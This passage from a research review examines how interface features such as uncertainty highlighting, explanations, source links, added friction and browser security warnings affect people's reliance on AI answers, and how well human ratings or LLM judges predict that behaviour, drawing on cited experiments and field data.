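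The tool was mostly right on the first two choices, and all three groups did well. On the third, it tended to confuse cargo space with the seats up and cargo space with the seats down. On that choice, 26% of people shown plain text chose the right car, compared with 53% of those shown text marked in red and 58% of those shown text marked in red and green.

The search logs also showed how this happened. In the plain-text group, 19 people put the whole comparison into their first query on both the second and third choices. All of them got a right answer on the second choice and a wrong one on the third, and only two asked a meaningful follow-up question each time. In the highlighted groups, people who searched this way noticed the red and asked again more often, with 5 of 24 following up on the second choice and 15 of 31 on the third.

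The setup favored the highlighting, though, because Spatharioti and colleagues had given the tool correct measurements for every query except the first one in the third task. The red marks therefore fell mostly on real errors, and anyone who asked again was likely to get the right number. The comparison also used only one question and about forty people per group.

The same kind of signal helped programmers much less. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 employees of a large technology company three short, faulty programs to fix. The programs were written by Codex, an OpenAI coding model they used in 2022 that has also long been superseded. Each programmer saw one program with no highlighting, one with highlighting on the tokens to which Codex had given a low probability, and one with highlighting on the tokens that other programmers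 had changed when they fixed the same code.

Probability-based highlighting gave no benefit on any measure. Programmers had a maximum of ten minutes and took an average of 9.6 with it and 9.3 with no highlighting. They took 8.6 minutes with edit-based highlighting, significantly less than with probability-based highlighting. Their code passed 50% of the tests with edit-based highlighting, 38% with none, and 30% with probability-based highlighting, but there were so few participants that these differences could be due to chance.

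Highlighting based on probability did badly because code can be improbable and still correct. A new variable can have many good names, so the model gives each one a low probability, and the name it generates is highlighted even though it needs no attention. In a program for converting numbers to base 7, the probability-based version highlighted correct words such as "if" and "return." The edit-based version highlighted a single stray zero, and deleting it was enough to make the program pass the tests.

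The two versions colored almost the same amount of code, 205 and 203 characters, so someone reviewing contrast, density and legibility would have given them the same score. A reviewer able to find the bugs could easily have told them apart, and current models are far better at finding bugs than Codex was. A model judge could therefore probably have picked the better design if asked to check where the color fell. However, the edit-based version was close to a best case, since it depended on nine other programmers having already worked on the same tasks. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that a real product could learn from large records of programmers' edits.

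### When highlighting increases agreement

A more recent experiment found that highlighting made people agree with the AI more often. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an answer that GPT-4o-mini had written beforehand. Half the answers were wrong. People could follow links or search Google before deciding. A quarter of them saw no information about uncertainty, while the others saw one of three displays:

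- a bar with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer
- a diagram that broke the answer into supporting and opposing arguments, each with its own score
- red shading on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability

People accepted the AI's answer 73.0% of the time with shaded words and 67.4% of the time with no display. Acceptance rose by about the same amount for right answers (from 82.7% to 88.6%) and wrong ones (from 51.7% to 57.3%). Accuracy barely changed, from 65.7% to 64.8%. The effect only just reached statistical significance and needs to be replicated, but there is no sign that red shading made people more cautious, as it is supposed to.

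One possible reason is that people assume the unshaded words have been checked. *SpanUQ* (2026), which introduces a method for estimating uncertainty phrase by phrase, warns about this. It adds that the problem is worst when a model repeats the same false claim every time, because methods that look for inconsistency then find very little uncertainty. This is a warning to designers rather than a finding about users.

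The argument diagram, by contrast, left agreement and accuracy about the same, but people checked less. They clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without the diagram, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues think the diagram may have let people judge reliability without leaving the page. A reviewer would probably have liked it for the same reason, since it gives more information about where the AI might be wrong than any of the other displays. The reduced checking did not measurably lower accuracy in this experiment, but it might with a less reliable AI or better sources to check.

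The highlighting experiments differ in what the color marked and in what people could do about it:

| Task | What the color marked | How people could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a car | Doubtful numbers, mostly real errors | Ask the tool again | Accuracy about doubled |
| Fixing code, by edits | Code that others had changed | Run the tests | Faster than with probability-based color |
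| Fixing code, by probability | Unlikely code, often correct | Run the tests | No benefit |
| LSAT questions | Unlikely words | Reread and think again | Less over-reliance, perhaps more under-reliance |
| Medical questions | Unlikely words | Links and web search | More agreement, same accuracy |

Where the highlighting appeared explains much of this. It helped when it marked errors, most clearly in the code experiment, where the same people did the same kind of work with both versions. Easy checking probably helped too. A second query took the car buyers a few seconds, while rereading a hard logic question is about as much work as answering it.

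Neither factor explains why shading words lowered reliance on the LSAT questions and raised it on the medical ones. Both experiments used probabilities from closely related models. But Bo and colleagues had participants answer the LSAT questions before seeing the advice, so the shading may have given them a reason to keep their answers, while participants in the medical experiment had no earlier answer to keep. Testing this would require varying whether people answer first while keeping the questions and shading the same.

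### Explanations and links to sources

Chatbots usually explain their answers, and many add links. Whether to show an explanation the model has already written is partly an interface decision, because the software can hide it. Adding links is closer to a purely interface-level intervention.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and links in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They showed 308 people eight yes-or-no or two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The answers were presented as coming from a fictional AI system called Theta, but ChatGPT wrote the text and Perplexity, an AI search engine, found the links. Each person saw right and wrong answers in four forms: alone, with an explanation, with three links, and with both. The last row of the table gives the share of correct decisions for an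 AI that is right half the time, calculated from the other two rows.

| | Answer alone | Explanation | Links | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Correct decisions | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Links made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, which few other changes in this section did.

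The best form again depends on how often the AI is right. If acceptance rates stayed the same, links alone would lead to the most correct decisions up to an accuracy of about 57%, and links combined with an explanation would lead to the most above that. Explanations alone would overtake links alone at about 75%. The "harmful" explanations could therefore be a good choice in a reliable product, if the total number of correct decisions matters and not how serious each mistake is.

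These numbers come from unusual questions. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than the right ones. As a result, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones when they saw the answer alone.

It is less clear how the links worked, because 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. When the AI was wrong, people got 37.0% of questions right if they had clicked a link, 24.2% if they were shown links but hadn't clicked, and 19.5% if they weren't shown links. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful or doubtful to begin with. Even if they would otherwise have done no better than average, clicking accounts for only a little over half of the improvement. The rest could be chance, or the links could have changed how people read the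 answer even when they didn't open them.

Low click rates also appear in other studies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which explanations and links helped reduce over-reliance, although few people inspected the evidence. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) watched 12 students use nine real chatbots and asked them to judge whether each answer was accurate. Even so, the students hovered over or clicked fewer than a quarter of the references on every system. The nine products place references differently, some in a sidebar, some in a footer and some above the answer. But their answers and sources also differ, so the comparison can't show which placement works best, and 12 students would be too few anyway.

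Kim and colleagues also noticed that three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by accident, so the difference may partly reflect the particular questions. A model judge would very likely detect such contradictions, and might therefore predict that users would too.

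### Making people stop and think

Designers can also add a step between the user and the answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) borrowed this idea from medicine, where checklists and compulsory pauses, which psychologists call cognitive forcing functions, interrupt doctors' snap judgments. The experiment predates ChatGPT and used a simulated AI with planned errors, so it is better evidence about how people react to added steps than about any current system.

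The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavor. The AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Two designs showed its suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also showed a confidence percentage when the AI's confidence was low. In three other designs, participants had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or commit to their own answer first. A further condition had no AI.

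When the AI suggested the wrong ingredient, people followed the suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately and 48% of the time if they had to take an extra step. With the extra step, the share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. But people without any AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so the extra step recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. The experiment found no clear difference among the three kinds of step, and the confidence percentage did no better than the explanation alone.

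Across all questions, friction made almost no difference. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that people did slightly worse with friction when the AI was right, at roughly 67% compared with 72%. This loss offset most of the gain on questions the AI got wrong. Bo and colleagues found the same trade-off with highlighting in a different task.

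The earlier experiment may also help explain why the later one found such modest effects. Bo and colleagues required everyone, including people who saw plain advice, to commit to an answer first, which was one of the three forced steps that Buçinca and colleagues had tested. They acknowledge that this is a form of cognitive forcing. Their results therefore show what a disclaimer or highlighting adds for people who have already stopped to think, unlike someone who pastes a question straight into a chatbot.

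Buçinca and colleagues also tested whether friction helped some people more than others, splitting participants into high and low groups by need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. On the full task, which required both the right ingredient and the best replacement, friction raised the high group's success rate when the AI was wrong from 2% to 11%. The low group went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. The researchers conclude that friction mainly helps people who already like to think hard. But on the easier measure, finding the right ingredient, both groups gained by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group. Unequal benefit is a reasonable worry, but the evidence for it depends on the measure.

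A display shown before a task can also change how people use AI during it. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) asked 149 people in India and the United States to write two short texts with an AI offering suggestions. Some first saw a bar chart of the AI's "values," based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from an international survey. Seeing the chart reduced the AI-written share of the text by an average of 20%.

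An essay about one's favorite food has no right answer, so this isn't a reduction in over-reliance in the sense used so far. It is an improvement only if people should write more of the essay themselves. The researchers wanted them to because AI suggestions tend to make everyone's writing alike and more Western. People also learned little from the chart about the suggestions they would see, most of which were neutral on the values it showed. Like the disclaimer, the chart was a general reminder that changed what people did without helping them identify which suggestions to distrust.

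### People the experiments left out

Experiments on people can also overstate how much attention a display gets, because researchers often remove participants who don't pay attention.

Villavicencio and colleagues dropped 83 of 275 people for failing screening questions or attention checks. Buçinca and colleagues dropped 49 of 260 because they kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate. Such exclusions are sensible if some participants are clicking at random to get paid. But real products have inattentive users too, so an effect measured among the remaining participants may be larger than the effect in use. In the other large experiments, Bo and colleagues excluded only 3 of 400 people, and Kim and colleagues only 12 of 320.

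*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three kinds of supporting information for AI answers about articles, with 54 people per group. In one group, the researchers discarded an article if the participant had never opened the PDF. In the other two, they discarded it if the participant had looked up support for fewer than four of five answers. They replaced participants who lost two or more articles this way. This design can show which kind of evidence helps people who read it, but not how much the evidence helps when a product offers it to everyone. If people behave as they did in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, most will never open it.

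### Which results were predictable

Nobody in these experiments asked an outside reviewer or a model to predict the results, so any list of surprises depends on hindsight. The researchers wrote down some of their own expectations, which are the closest thing to a record of expert predictions.

Researchers only partly predicted the results of these experiments. Buçinca and colleagues correctly expected friction to help when the AI was wrong, but it did not improve decisions overall, as they had also expected it to. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected highlighting likely edits to be more useful than highlighting unlikely code, and they were right at least about speed. Villavicencio and colleagues expected accuracy to differ between their displays but found no significant difference. Gao and colleagues expected people to write more distinctively if the chart compared the AI's values with their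 own, since a comparison would be easier to understand, but only the simpler charts without the comparison had this effect.

These specialists had designed the interfaces themselves and knew the literature. Their errors suggest that judgments people or models make from looking at the screen deserve limited confidence, even when the reasoning is good.

Some of the results would surprise only readers unfamiliar with earlier studies. By 2021, Buçinca and colleagues could already cite evidence that explanations failed to reduce over-reliance and might increase it, even though they give users something to check. Kim and colleagues describe their own result as consistent with earlier research. A language model trained on those papers might well predict that result but still be unable to predict the effect of an untested display.

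The results that were harder to predict depended on both the display and something outside it. Color that marks doubtful words looks the same whether or not those words are wrong, and a link looks equally helpful whether 5% or 50% of users will open it. To predict the effects, a judge would need to know the AI's error rate, where its errors occur, how easily users can check its answers, and whether users have already formed an opinion. An evaluator can include some of these facts in the prompt, but usually only after collecting data on the product and its users.

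The wording of an uncertainty statement can also matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite earlier work in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. Both phrasings would pass a rubric that requires the system to disclose uncertainty.

The experiments provide very little evidence about how stakes affect people's use of AI answers. Some participants got small bonuses for good performance and others got a flat fee, but nobody stood to lose money or health by trusting a wrong answer. Even the medical questions were not about anyone's actual illness. Higher stakes might make people check more, or might make them defer to a system that seems more likely than they are to be right. No experiment varied the stakes while keeping the display the same, so differences in stakes can't be used to explain why the studies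 disagree.

The experiments provide even less evidence about repeated exposure. Each person who saw the disclaimer saw it only four times. Bo and colleagues warn that habituation could weaken its effect in daily use, and suggest that it may work best for new or occasional users.

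## When people's ratings do not match what they do

Developers usually check an LLM judge by having people rate the same designs and measuring how closely the scores agree. A later section describes a benchmark of this kind for judges that read screenshots. High agreement means the judge can replace the raters, but people may not act as their ratings suggest.

A judge that copied people's ratings perfectly would predict behavior exactly as well as the ratings do. For a judge that copies them imperfectly, let r₁ be the correlation between its scores and the ratings across a set of designs, and r₂ the correlation between the ratings and the behavior the designer wants. The judge's own correlation with that behavior must then lie in this range:

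r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

If a judge's scores correlate with people's ratings at r₁ = 0.8, which would look like a successful validation, and the ratings correlate with behavior at r₂ = 0.2, the correlation between the judge's scores and behavior could be anywhere from −0.43 to 0.75. It is 0.16 if the judge's departures from the ratings are unrelated to behavior. A judge could also depart from the ratings because it predicts what users will do better than the raters do, but a test against ratings would count that as error.

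### Preferred explanations and missed errors

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people 24 pictures of meals with the output of a simulated AI that was wrong a quarter of the time. The AI decided whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. For half the meals, the explanation was four pictures of meals that the AI classed as similar. For the other half, it was a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognized.

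In one experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide, an artificial task that researchers often use to test explanations. In the other, 65 people saw the AI's recommendation and judged the fat content themselves.

| | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred when predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred when making the decision | 37% | 63% |
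| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preferences and trust both reversed when the task changed. When they made the decisions themselves, most preferred the ingredient lists, even though people caught fewer of the AI's errors with them. Since the question had only two possible answers, the last row implies over-reliance rates of 37% with similar meals and 52% with ingredient lists. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

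The preferred explanations didn't lead to noticeably worse decisions overall, though. If the AI is right 75% of the time, these figures work out to 74% correct decisions with similar meals and 73% with ingredient lists. Taken at face value, they imply that ingredient lists would lead to more correct decisions once the AI was right more than about 83% of the time, although the three-point difference when the AI was right could be due to chance. The ratings didn't show which explanation helped people catch errors, which is what matters most for a safety measure.

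The ratings matched people's performance better when the difference between designs was larger. People who saw explanations trusted the AI more and found it more helpful than 19 others who saw only its recommendations. They also made more correct decisions, 74% compared with 68%.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that preferences reversed because the tasks demanded different amounts of attention. To predict the AI's decision, people had to study the explanation, and they found the ingredient lists more tiring to study. When making their own decisions, they could skip that work and accept the recommendation. They may also have taken the more demanding explanation as a sign of competence. The experiments didn't measure attention, so this is a guess, but a follow-up study gives it some support. When 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar meals, as people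 had in the prediction task. Talking may have made them examine explanations they would otherwise have skimmed.

Even an LLM judge that closely matches human ratings may be matching the ratings of people who study a design rather than people who use it.

### Lower trust without less reliance

A more recent experiment, *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), found a gap between people's trust and their behavior when they used a tool meant to make them more careful. The tool splits a chatbot's answer into separate claims, matches each one with evidence from scientific papers, and lists relevant claims that the answer left out. The experiment compared it with a more ordinary design, in which clicking a highlighted sentence brings up the source passage.

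The participants were 26 researchers and engineers at NASA. Each had to improve two drafts, one in each interface, and was advised to spend about 20 minutes on each draft. Google's Gemini had written the drafts, which were about 300 words long and discussed four papers on Mars missions. One draft compared the papers, and the other defended one of them against criticism. While editing, participants could ask a chatbot about the papers.

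Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured trust with a questionnaire and reliance by how much of the draft survived:

reliance = 1 − (word edits / number of words in the longer version)

Word edits are the additions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the draft into the final text, not counting changes to common words such as "the." A score of 1 means the person changed nothing except possibly those common words.

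| | Source passages | PaperTrail | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model, out of 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 | Yes |
| Reliance, from 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 | No |
| Confidence in the result, out of 7 | 4.27 | 4.05 | No |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 | Yes |

A judge that predicted the trust ratings perfectly would have indicated that PaperTrail made researchers more cautious, but there was no sign of this in their editing. Checking the trust questionnaire against behavior in the ordinary interface wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because people there who trusted the model more also kept more of its text, with a correlation of 0.57. With PaperTrail, the correlation was 0.06. Both figures are imprecise because there were so few participants, but they illustrate how a measure that works on an existing design can fail on a new one.

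Martin-Boyle and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Learning a complicated interface may have taken attention away from editing. People may have trusted the interface more even as they trusted the model less, so the two effects canceled out. Or PaperTrail may have reassured some users and alarmed others. Over half the participants also complained about having too little time, and the chatbot took about 90 seconds to answer a new question. One participant said they relied on the AI more and checked it less because time was short.

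The measure of reliance also has weaknesses. Someone might leave a sentence unchanged because they had checked it, or because they expected PaperTrail to flag any problem. Nobody graded the final texts. PaperTrail also marked claims in the chatbot's answers but not in the draft, so a researcher who came to distrust the model still had to work out which sentences to change. The experiment better supports the conclusion that people can lose trust without changing their behavior than the conclusion that claim-by-claim evidence cannot change behavior.

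Other studies have found the same gap between what people say about AI and how much they rely on it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained that AI invented facts and was weak at mathematics, yet they relied on it heavily, partly because asking it was socially easier than asking a human expert.

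But the ratings in these studies still had some value. In the experiments with the unhelpful assistant, ratings mostly tracked reliance. When people got no feedback on their answers, their ratings still reflected the quality of the advice to some extent, but their reliance didn't, so they had noticed something about the assistant without acting on it. A designer who collected both measures would know that a stronger warning about reliability might not help, because people already believed the assistant was unreliable.

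### How often preference predicts performance

Researchers debated whether users' preferences match their performance long before chatbots. Bailey (1993) argued that designers should treat preference and performance as separate goals, and that only performance tests could ensure acceptable performance. Nielsen and Levy's *Measuring usability* (1994) was more encouraging. It reviewed 57 studies and found that in about three quarters of cases, users preferred the interface they performed best with.

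A 75% chance that users prefer the better-performing interface is well above the 50% expected from guessing, and it would be good enough for many decisions about ordinary software. A judge trained to match users' preferences would do somewhat worse. If it agreed with users on 80% of pairs and its disagreements fell at random, it would pick the better-performing interface 65% of the time (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25).

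Nielsen and Levy could record only which interface did better, because the published papers gave too little statistical detail. Hornbæk and Law (2007) measured how strongly satisfaction and performance were related in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*. They requested the raw data from 386 studies and obtained 73 usable sets. Satisfaction had an average correlation of 0.16 with effectiveness (such as errors and completed tasks) and 0.20 with efficiency (mostly speed). Squaring these correlations shows that satisfaction accounted for only about 3% to 4% of the variation in performance.

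Correlations between satisfaction and performance were much more consistent in direction than in size. Satisfaction correlated positively with effectiveness in 86% of studies and with efficiency in 81%. In studies that recorded preferences, people made errors about 13% of the time with the interface they preferred and 18% with the one they didn't. People were less good at judging their own performance. In six studies that compared how accurate participants thought they had been with how accurate they were, the correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.80, and Hornbæk and Law couldn't distinguish the average, 0.22, from zero.

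The strongest case for ratings comes from *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (Sauro and Lewis, 2009), which used data from 90 usability tests of products such as printers and accounting software. Ratings given right after a task had a correlation of 0.51 with whether people completed it and −0.47 with how long it took. For ratings given at the end of the test, the correlations were only 0.24 and −0.25. An evaluator who has to use ratings should therefore collect them right after each task.

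These results may not carry over to AI safety measures, because ratings can reflect only the failures that people notice. The tasks were things like filing an expense report or loading paper into a printer, and someone who can't get the paper in knows it and gives a low rating. But someone who accepts a false answer from a chatbot usually doesn't know it's false, and may give a high rating because the answer came quickly.

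The correlations also reflect differences between people more than differences between designs. In most of the tests that Sauro and Lewis collected, a single group used a single product, so the results show that people who struggled gave lower ratings. A developer choosing between warnings needs to know whether the higher-rated one works better, which these results don't show.

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, shows how much comparing users can differ from comparing designs. Across all participants, trust in the AI had a correlation of 0.43 with following its advice, but within each of the three versions of the explanation the correlation was negative, between −0.17 and −0.35. Both can be true only if people tended to follow the advice more in the versions they trusted more. Trust ratings were therefore a reasonable guide to which versions would make people follow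 the AI, even though they were misleading about which people would follow it within a version. Three versions are too few to generalize from, but the example shows that a weak or negative correlation among users isn't enough to determine whether ratings can rank designs.

### Which questions a rating can answer

Ratings are the natural way to learn about people's experience, such as whether they find a screen pleasant or trustworthy, or a break reminder irritating. Their experience also matters for safety, since people may switch off a tool they dislike. PaperTrail's designers learned something from its low usability scores, and from complaints about clutter on a small laptop, that they couldn't have learned from the editing data. A judge that reproduces such ratings is useful for the same purposes.

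Researchers have to observe what people do to learn whether they noticed a warning, opened a source, rejected a wrong answer or stopped chatting. They can measure comprehension either with a rating, such as agreement with "I understand what the orange means", or with a performance test that asks people what the orange means and marks their answers.

Relying on satisfaction ratings is particularly risky for safety measures, because many of them work by slowing people down. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite earlier research, including the experiment on cognitive forcing functions, in which making people engage with explanations could leave them less satisfied. A team that chose an approval prompt by satisfaction alone might end up with the one that was easiest to click through.

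Designers of ordinary software sometimes accept lower satisfaction for a similar reason. *why we care more about effectiveness than efficiency or satisfaction* (2017), a post on a British government blog, describes a form that didn't move people automatically from one box to the next. People complained about this in tests but still filled in the form quickly, and the designers left the feature out because they knew of no version that worked for everyone. The post adds that for most government services, how people feel is closely tied to whether they get the right outcome. That tie is weaker for approval prompts, because someone who approves a harmful command without reading it may be happy until the damage appears.

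Tuning a design to increase trust can be worse than ignoring trust. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when its explanations were misleading than when they revealed the bias. A model judge that accurately predicted trust ratings would score the misleading explanations higher.

These criticisms apply equally to studies in which people only fill in a questionnaire. Recruiting more participants makes the average rating more precise, but it doesn't bring that rating any closer to what people would do. If a team would otherwise survey people about screenshots, it may lose very little by using an LLM judge that agrees closely with such surveys, and the judge costs much less.

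## Field and product data on warnings, consent notices and approval prompts

A company can often see how people respond to a warning without asking them to rate it, because its software can record what they click. Browser makers were doing this long before chatbots. Browser warnings are similar to the approval prompts that AI agents show, because both interrupt a task, describe a danger that most people can't check for themselves, and offer a way to carry on.

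### Twenty-five million browser warnings

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) tested whether people ignore browser warnings, as many security specialists then assumed. Their data covered 25,405,944 full-page warnings shown to Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox users who had agreed to share usage statistics. The warnings were of three kinds. Malware warnings appear before a site that might infect the computer, and phishing warnings before a site that tries to trick people, for example into giving up a password. SSL warnings appear when the browser can't confirm that it has a secure connection to the right website. An attacker may be intercepting the traffic, but often the site's owner has misconfigured the server.

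The table shows the click-through rates.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People usually heeded five of the six warnings. The exception was Chrome's SSL warning, which had a click-through rate 37 percentage points higher than Firefox's. The difference may not be due to the warning's design, because people were not randomly assigned to browsers and the browsers also differed in other ways.

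Chrome didn't let people click through warnings on some sensitive sites, such as PayPal, where they might have been most careful. Akhawe and Felt calculated that this could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap. Firefox also remembered when someone had accepted a site, but Chrome warned them again on every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one badly configured site and visits another nine times. In Firefox they see two warnings and click through one, a rate of 50%. In Chrome they see ten and click through nine, a rate of 90% for the same behavior. The Firefox figure for SSL also came from only 10,976 warnings, shown to people who had chosen to run a test version of the browser.

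### Testing the designs at random

*Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, 2014) tested a copy of Firefox's warning in Chrome to separate the effect of the design from that of the people using it. The study randomly assigned Chrome users to the existing warning or one of six experimental designs and recorded 130,754 warnings over ten days in August 2013.

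| Design | Click-through rate |
|---|---|
| Existing Chrome warning | 67.9% |
| Chrome warning with a policeman | 68.9% |
| Chrome warning with a criminal | 66.5% |
| Chrome warning with a red traffic light | 68.8% |
| Copy of the Firefox warning | 56.1% |
| Firefox copy without its human figure | 55.9% |
| Firefox copy in Google's house style | 55.8% |

The copy of Firefox's warning lowered the click-through rate by 12 percentage points. It left out the confirmation pop-up at the end of the real warning, which Felt and colleagues estimated would have lowered the rate by another 8 points. Design therefore accounted for between a third and a half of the difference between the browsers, so crediting the whole difference to Firefox's design would have overestimated its effect by a factor of two to three, even with millions of observations.

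Most of the researchers' other predictions were wrong, though they had good reasons for them. They expected human figures to make people more cautious, because earlier experiments had found that people behave more considerately near pictures of watching eyes. The image of the criminal lowered the click-through rate by just 1.4 points, and the policeman didn't lower it at all. Google's house style made no real difference either, though they expected it to make people less cautious because the warning would stand out less. An LLM judge trained on the same research might well have made the same mistakes.

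The researchers had also expected an extra step to put people off. In the Firefox copies, people had to click "I Understand the Risks" before a button to proceed appeared. Of those who clicked the first button, 98% also clicked the second, so few people changed their minds between the two clicks. This result doesn't measure how many people the first button deterred, because none of the Firefox copies let people proceed with a single click.

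### Clearer text and a more prominent button

The next experiment tested the text and the visual design separately. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) rewrote Chrome's warning, following published advice to be brief, specific and free of jargon. They replaced a title about the site's security certificate not being trusted with "Your connection is not private", followed by a sentence about attackers who might steal passwords, messages or credit cards. The text's SMOG score, which estimates the school grade needed to read it, fell from 11.0 to 6.6.

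The researchers then tested whether people understood the warning. They used one-question online surveys, which drew 7,537 responses and also covered the text of three other browsers' warnings. One question asked what might happen if someone ignored the warning while checking email. With the new text, 49.2% correctly answered that a hacker might read the email, compared with 37.7% with the old text. The question had only two possible answers, so guessing would have produced about 50% correct answers.

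Another question asked what a hacker might see if someone ignored a warning on Bank of America's website. With either version of the text, only 18% chose the intended answer, bank statements. Most people chose "All of the above", which included their friends' photos and the documents on their own computer. The new text was simpler, as the readability formula indicated, but it did little to help people understand the danger.

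In the summer of 2014, Felt and colleagues also ran a field experiment with users of pre-release versions of Chrome. This time they reported adherence, which is 100% minus the click-through rate.

| Text | Design | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, gray background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

Changing the text alone raised adherence by 1.2 points. Each version appeared about 4,000 to 4,600 times, so if the observations are independent, the true effect of the text probably lies between about −1 and +3 points. The new gray design raised adherence by another 26 points. It made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link to the site behind a button labeled "Advanced," whereas the two choices had looked equally important in the old design.

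Google released the gray version to everyone in August 2014. Adherence rose from 37% in the last month of the old warning to 62% just after the release. If nothing else changed, the new version led users to heed about 5 million more of the 20.2 million warnings that Google recorded in those first few weeks. Several months later, adherence was still 61%. A before-and-after comparison can pick up other changes, but this one agrees with a randomized experiment.

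A model judge could have done well or badly on these comparisons, depending on what the evaluator showed it. Given only the text, it would probably have preferred the new wording and predicted an improvement that barely appeared. Given screenshots, it might well have predicted, as Felt and colleagues did, that a bright safe button and a hidden unsafe link would change behavior. But a judge scoring the warnings on how much they stood out would probably have chosen yellow over gray. Felt and colleagues also thought yellow was promising enough to test, but it did 5 points worse than gray.

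Higher adherence also doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. The researchers couldn't tell which warnings came from real attacks, so they couldn't calculate how often people turned back from harmless sites. Some users may not have realized they could proceed, or may have opened the site in another browser. Google found no complaints in its help center from people who couldn't find the link to proceed, but people who give up or switch browsers often don't complain.

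### Why laboratory studies were gloomier

Laboratory studies had suggested that people were much less careful about browser warnings than field data indicate. In an experiment by Sunshine and colleagues, 55% to 60% of participants clicked through the SSL warning in Firefox 3. In a replication by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues, 80% clicked through the one in Firefox 3.5. Akhawe and Felt observed a click-through rate of 33% in the field, for a warning with the same layout but different wording.

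The new wording may explain some of this difference. But 46% of the participants in the replication said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Schechter and colleagues found a similar problem when they had 57 people log in to a bank's website, some with their own passwords and others with invented ones. Overall, 53% clicked through the warning, but the rate was 36% among those using their own passwords, who had more to lose.

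Many laboratory studies had also tested designs that browser makers later replaced, partly because the studies had shown how badly those designs worked. Early browsers used small icons and dialog boxes, while the warnings in the 2013 data filled the page. The older findings may therefore have been correct for the warnings tested without applying to the ones people saw by 2013.

Surveys can err in the opposite direction. When Sunshine and colleagues asked 409 people about browser warnings, fewer than half said they would continue to the website, but in the laboratory most people did.

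So tests on real people can still give unrealistic results. A simulated user that perfectly matched the laboratory results could predict people's behavior at home very poorly. The experiments on AI answers described earlier have a similar weakness, since participants had little to lose by accepting a wrong answer.

Laboratory studies may still be useful for comparing designs. If feeling safe raises click-through rates by the same amount for every warning, the difference between them stays the same. Sunshine and colleagues found that 55% of people clicked through Firefox 3's warning on a bank's website, compared with 90% for the warnings in Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7. But the difference could change if the laboratory affects some designs more than others. Someone who feels safe might ignore a warning about stolen passwords but still struggle to find a hidden button for continuing.

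Field data have gaps too. The browser statistics covered only people who agreed to share them, about 1% of Firefox users. They recorded what people clicked but not what they understood, so Google needed a survey to learn that the new wording hadn't made the danger clear.

### The same notice in different circumstances

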